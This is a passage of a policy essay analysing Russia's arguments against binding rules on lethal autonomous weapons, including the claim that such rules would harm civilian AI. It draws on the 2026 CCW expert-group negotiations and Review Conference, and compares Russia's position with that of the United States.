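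This is probably the best case Russia could make, but it does not justify having no treaty. The Australia Group is older than the Chemical Weapons Convention, so rejecting the convention would not have prevented the group's controls. Article XI of the convention at least gives states that object to those controls a legal text to rely on. Parties can also update a treaty if they plan for it. In 2019 the convention's parties added the Novichok nerve agents to its lists through a procedure simpler than a full amendment. The danger of a lasting mistake is a good reason to write a short protocol that defines the weapons by what they do and sets out how it can be revised.

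A peaceful-uses clause might not have changed Russia's position. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at the Review Conference in November 2026. Those objections would apply equally to a treaty that protected civilian AI.

Having no treaty could also harm civilian AI. In a July 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They warned that such weapons could cause a "major public backlash against AI" and reduce AI's benefits to society. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists, who had broadly supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and to physicists who had supported the ban on blinding lasers.

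In August 2017, less than three months before Russia's first paper, 116 founders and leaders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the CCW's parties. They said they were raising the alarm because others might repurpose their technology for autonomous weapons, and they asked the parties to find a way to protect people from these weapons. Russia treated the same overlap between civilian and military technology as a reason for restraint in making rules.

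The people who signed these letters chose to do so and may not represent their whole field. They wrote before states had a draft text, so they could not judge how its wording would affect their work. Nobody has tested their prediction of a backlash. Their views still matter because they were building the civilian technology that Russia says it wants to protect, and a badly written ban could have hurt their work.

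## How does the argument fit Russia's wider resistance to new rules?

Russia would still have several reasons to oppose a treaty if it dropped its argument about civilian AI. They concern existing law, the state of the technology, the accuracy of autonomous weapons, human control and the choice of forum, and most have little to do with civilian work.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia's most consistent argument has been that international humanitarian law (IHL) already covers autonomous weapons. The Russian Federation's *Потенциальные возможности и ограничения военного применения смертоносных автономных систем вооружений* (2019), a paper for the GGE on the military potential and limits of LAWS, argues in detail that existing restrictions apply in full to highly automated weapons and need no adapting. For example, armed forces may not use LAWS indiscriminately or against civilians, and the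 person planning an operation decides whether and how to use them. In November 2026, the United States, Russia and Israel still opposed binding rules on the grounds that existing law is sufficient, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

Supporters of a treaty agree that IHL applies, but they expect states to interpret it differently. Austria warned in September 2026 of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee. For instance, IHL requires attackers to take precautions but sets no limit on how long a drone may search for targets on its own. One army might allow ten minutes and another ten hours, and both could claim to follow the law unless a treaty set a common limit.

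In its 2019 paper, Russia also rejected a mandatory international system of legal reviews for LAWS. It said that it already meets its obligations under Article 36, and that a state-wide system checks prototypes at every stage of development. Other states cannot see the results. The system is hard to reconcile with Russia's claim that military developments are hard to separate from civilian ones, because Russian officials evidently know which prototypes are weapons, though a government that ordered a prototype can tell this more easily than a foreign inspector could.

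### Are new rules premature?

In 2017 Russia's main complaint was that no working autonomous weapons existed for negotiators to regulate. However, the CCW's parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them on a battlefield. Waiting also makes a weapon harder to ban, because governments are less willing to give it up once they have paid for it and trained soldiers to use it.

Russia's claim that LAWS do not exist is harder to defend now. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that armed forces have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. "AI-assisted" may only mean that software helps a human operator, so these cases may not all involve LAWS. Russia can also still make its claim because its definition of LAWS covers only fully autonomous systems.

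Russia still opposes new rules on autonomous weapons. On the day the Review Conference opened, the Russian state broadcaster RT reported in *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026) that Russia considered additional international restrictions and bans premature.

### Accuracy and human control

In its 2019 paper, Russia said it expected lethal autonomous weapons to make fewer errors than human operators and to aim more accurately at military targets, which would reduce accidental strikes on civilians. It suggested using them to destroy military facilities, guard nuclear power plants and dams, eliminate terrorist groups and protect civilians. The United States had made a similar case in a 2018 paper on the technology's humanitarian benefits.

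The claim is plausible for some tasks, since a machine does not get tired or frightened. But Russia gave no error rates or test results in the paper. It also listed an operator's "ethical, religious or moral stance" among the causes of harm that autonomous systems could reduce. That stance can include prejudices that lead to atrocities, but it also includes the conscience that can make a soldier refuse an order to attack people who are trying to surrender.

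Even if some autonomous weapons are more accurate, that is an argument against a total ban, not against rules. The two-tier approach would still permit a weapon that its users can control and direct at lawful targets.

Russia accepts human control in principle. In 2019 it wrote that a human operator or "the upper-level control system" should be able to change how a lethal autonomous weapons system operates or deactivate it. That control system could presumably be another machine. Russia wanted each state to choose the specific forms of control, a position it repeated in September 2026.

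Russia has also objected to the phrase "meaningful human control", which many treaty supporters use, arguing that it is not a legal concept and politicises the talks. Russia is right that the phrase is not in current IHL, but states could give it legal meaning by defining it in a treaty. Russia has also accepted something close to it, because the GGE's final report still requires human control and judgement for compliance with international law, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much control is enough and whether other states can have a say in that.

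### Where should states negotiate?

Russia wants states to discuss LAWS only within the CCW. In September 2026 its delegate called the Convention "the best possible platform" and said that discussions elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to the United Nations transcript. A year earlier, a senior Russian diplomat told the General Assembly's disarmament committee of his country's "unwavering commitment" to the CCW (Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*).

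Russia voted against the General Assembly's resolutions on LAWS in 2023 and 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) calls the second resolution's goal unacceptable. Russia also voted against ten individual paragraphs of that resolution. The Assembly adopted it by 166 votes to 3, with only Belarus and North Korea joining Russia. Because the General Assembly decides by majority, Russia could not block the resolution there, although it could have done so in the CCW.

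Russia also opposes the summits on responsible military AI. The Netherlands did not invite Russia to the first one in 2023, so Russia has some reason to complain of exclusion. This complaint does not apply to the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a seat, many more states than belong to the CCW.

A better argument for staying in the CCW is that its parties include all the major military powers. A modest rule that those powers follow might protect more people than a strict treaty they ignore. Russia has not joined the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines or the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, both negotiated outside the CCW.

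*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the head of the Norwegian Red Cross nevertheless wants states to prepare a similar process for autonomous weapons. A treaty made this way would not bind Russia, but it would bind the states that joined and might make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere. The case for negotiating in the CCW also depends on the major powers being willing to agree to something there.

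### What did Russia change in September 2026?

The GGE finished its report on 4 September after a day of closed negotiations. American and Russian diplomats, with about 10 legal experts in each delegation, spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, according to IANS's summary of a *Washington Post* account based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report on the same account for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

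The two delegations removed a requirement that LAWS operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, found that the final report also no longer mentioned explainability, traceability, or the design and development of the weapons, and that it referred only to IHL in places where earlier drafts had covered international law in general.

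Removing the references to design and development could help civilian researchers, but the other deletions are hard to explain this way. Requiring a soldier to check a target before an attack would not harm a farmer or a carmaker.

The reports do not show which of the two countries asked for each deletion or what reasons it gave during the talks, so they do not establish Russia's motives. But a wish to protect civilian AI would explain only a small part of what the two countries removed together.

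### The Review Conference of November 2026

Russia's first dispute with other states that November was about when and how observer organisations could speak. In the week before the Review Conference, the CCW's annual meetings on mines and booby traps and on explosive remnants of war both ended without adopting an agenda. According to Løvold, Russia would agree to the agenda only if observers spoke in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken these conditions, the whole segment would have to stop.

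Russia's main target was the European Union, which has taken part as an observer since 1995 and has often used its time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions would amount to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United Kingdom, Panama and the United States also objected.

The dispute continued into the Review Conference. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked adoption of the agenda on Monday 16 November. The quarrel was more about the war in Ukraine and the EU's standing than about autonomous weapons, but it used up time at a conference of only five days.

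When delegations reached the subject, they started from a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, a clear majority supported it, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The table shows his account of how the text changed over the week. Løvold works for Lex International Fund, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place in private.

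| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing IHL, and develop further rules "where appropriate" |
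| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The Straits Times reported that Russia spoke repeatedly on Friday to raise objections and propose minor amendments, and that Russian and American delegates gathered around the Swiss chair as the deadline approached. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Supporters of a treaty then dropped the requirement that the result be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed from the text.

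The Conference finally gave the experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. A later CCW meeting could adopt the result as a protocol, but Russia, the United States or any other party could block that decision too.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, called the outcome "an empty agreement". This is a little harsh, because the GGE's 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument, and the new one covers the instrument itself. Russia also gave some ground, since in September it had wanted the Group to "remain a forum for discussions". But the roughly 100 states that wanted binding rules gave up much more, accepting a process that may never produce any. Brazil's ambassador had argued on the last day that leaving with no deal would be terrible for the UN and for people generally.

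None of Russia's reported objections at the Conference concerned civilian AI. Løvold describes treaty supporters offering one concession after another on the legal status of the text, and does not mention Russia asking for a peaceful-uses clause in return. Such a request might have gone unreported, but it would have been an obvious one for a state mainly worried about civilian research.

### How does the United States compare?

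The United States also opposes a binding treaty and makes the same argument about existing law. It worked with Russia on the text in September and November, although it had objected to Russia's conditions for observers. It has also moved closer to Russia's position in the General Assembly, supporting the resolution on LAWS in 2023 but voting against the one in 2025.

The main difference is that the United States has a published national policy on autonomous weapons. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the government had not released it by late September. Tan notes that several of the directive's provisions resemble those removed from the UN text. American diplomats therefore helped remove international commitments similar to rules their own armed forces already had. This makes more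 sense if the United States wants to remain free to change those rules than if it finds them unworkable.

The United States also has a practical interest in the subject. According to IANS, *The Washington Post* has reported that US armed forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. This shows how far a company's general-purpose technology can enter the targeting process, though it does not show that the chatbot chose whom to attack.

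The United States has a much larger civilian AI industry than Russia, so it has more to lose if weapons rules damage civilian work. Yet reports on the November talks describe it as opposing new rules on the basis of existing law. A state can evidently oppose new rules, as Russia does, without sharing Russia's concern about civilian AI.

### How much weight does the civilian argument carry?

In the 2019 paper, Russia discusses military benefits, definitions, human control and legal reviews, but does not mention civilian research. In press reports from October and November 2026, the Foreign Ministry officials Postnikov and Vorontsov relied on existing law and did not mention civilian AI either. These reports are weak evidence of an omission, because journalists select what they print and Russia may have raised the subject in its full statements to the Conference. Still, the omission goes back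 several years and also occurs in Russia's own documents.

The civilian argument therefore looks like a supporting one. Even if new rules posed no threat to civilian AI, Russia would still have to drop its other objections before it accepted a treaty.

But Russia may still believe the argument, which it has repeated in some form since 2017. It is the only one of Russia's main arguments that appeals mainly to civilian interests, which makes it useful for persuading governments that have no plans to build autonomous weapons.

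### Why does Russia resist new rules?

The simplest explanation for Russia's resistance is that it wants the weapons. Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian arms control expert, warned in 2019 that saving money on military AI could lead to a catastrophic strategic loss later. Nikolai Markotkin and Elena Chernenko, writing for the Carnegie Moscow Center in 2020, attributed Russia's position to the interests of its defence industry and considered this normal for a country that makes unmanned vehicles.

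Events fit this explanation. In July 2017, four months before Russia's first paper to the GGE, the arms company Kalashnikov announced a gun module that would use neural networks to identify targets and make decisions. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on US policy on autonomous weapons, pointed out that Russian companies were marketing the kind of system that Russian diplomats called non-existent. Advertising a system does not prove that it works, so the diplomats may have been right that none existed in 2017, but they could hardly have thought that nobody was trying to build one.

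In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how other countries see Russian weapons, but its engineers had examined drones that Ukrainian forces recovered. In November 2025 Russia announced a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems.

Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of Russian military technology, explains Russia's position more sympathetically, pointing to its concern for its sovereignty and to real uncertainty about what the technology will be able to do. Concern for sovereignty would explain why Russia accepts human control but wants to decide its form. Uncertainty was a better explanation in 2017 than it is now, after years of heavy drone use in Ukraine.

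Military interest does not fully explain Russia's resistance, because a country behind the United States and China in AI might be expected to want limits on its rivals. Russia's view of itself as a great power may help explain the resistance. Russian leaders have long described a world with several centres of power, including Russia, and have insisted that other powers treat it as an equal. In 2020 Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia had regained its status as a country without which it is difficult or impossible to solve the world's problems. A government with this outlook would prefer a forum where nobody can outvote it and would resent standards written by Western states.

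This explanation fits Russia's behaviour towards the EU, the summits and the General Assembly well. It fits the September deletions less well, since there is no obvious reason why a great power could not accept a human check on targets. A simpler explanation may be that Russia doubts its rivals would obey limits on software that nobody can easily inspect, in which case a treaty would offer it little protection.

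Russia probably wants access to civilian technology partly for military reasons. According to Ukraine's military intelligence, the V2U ran on a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for civilian robots and other machines. Russia depends heavily on such foreign electronics. When it objects to export controls on AI, it is defending developing countries' access to civilian technology, but also its own supply of weapons parts.
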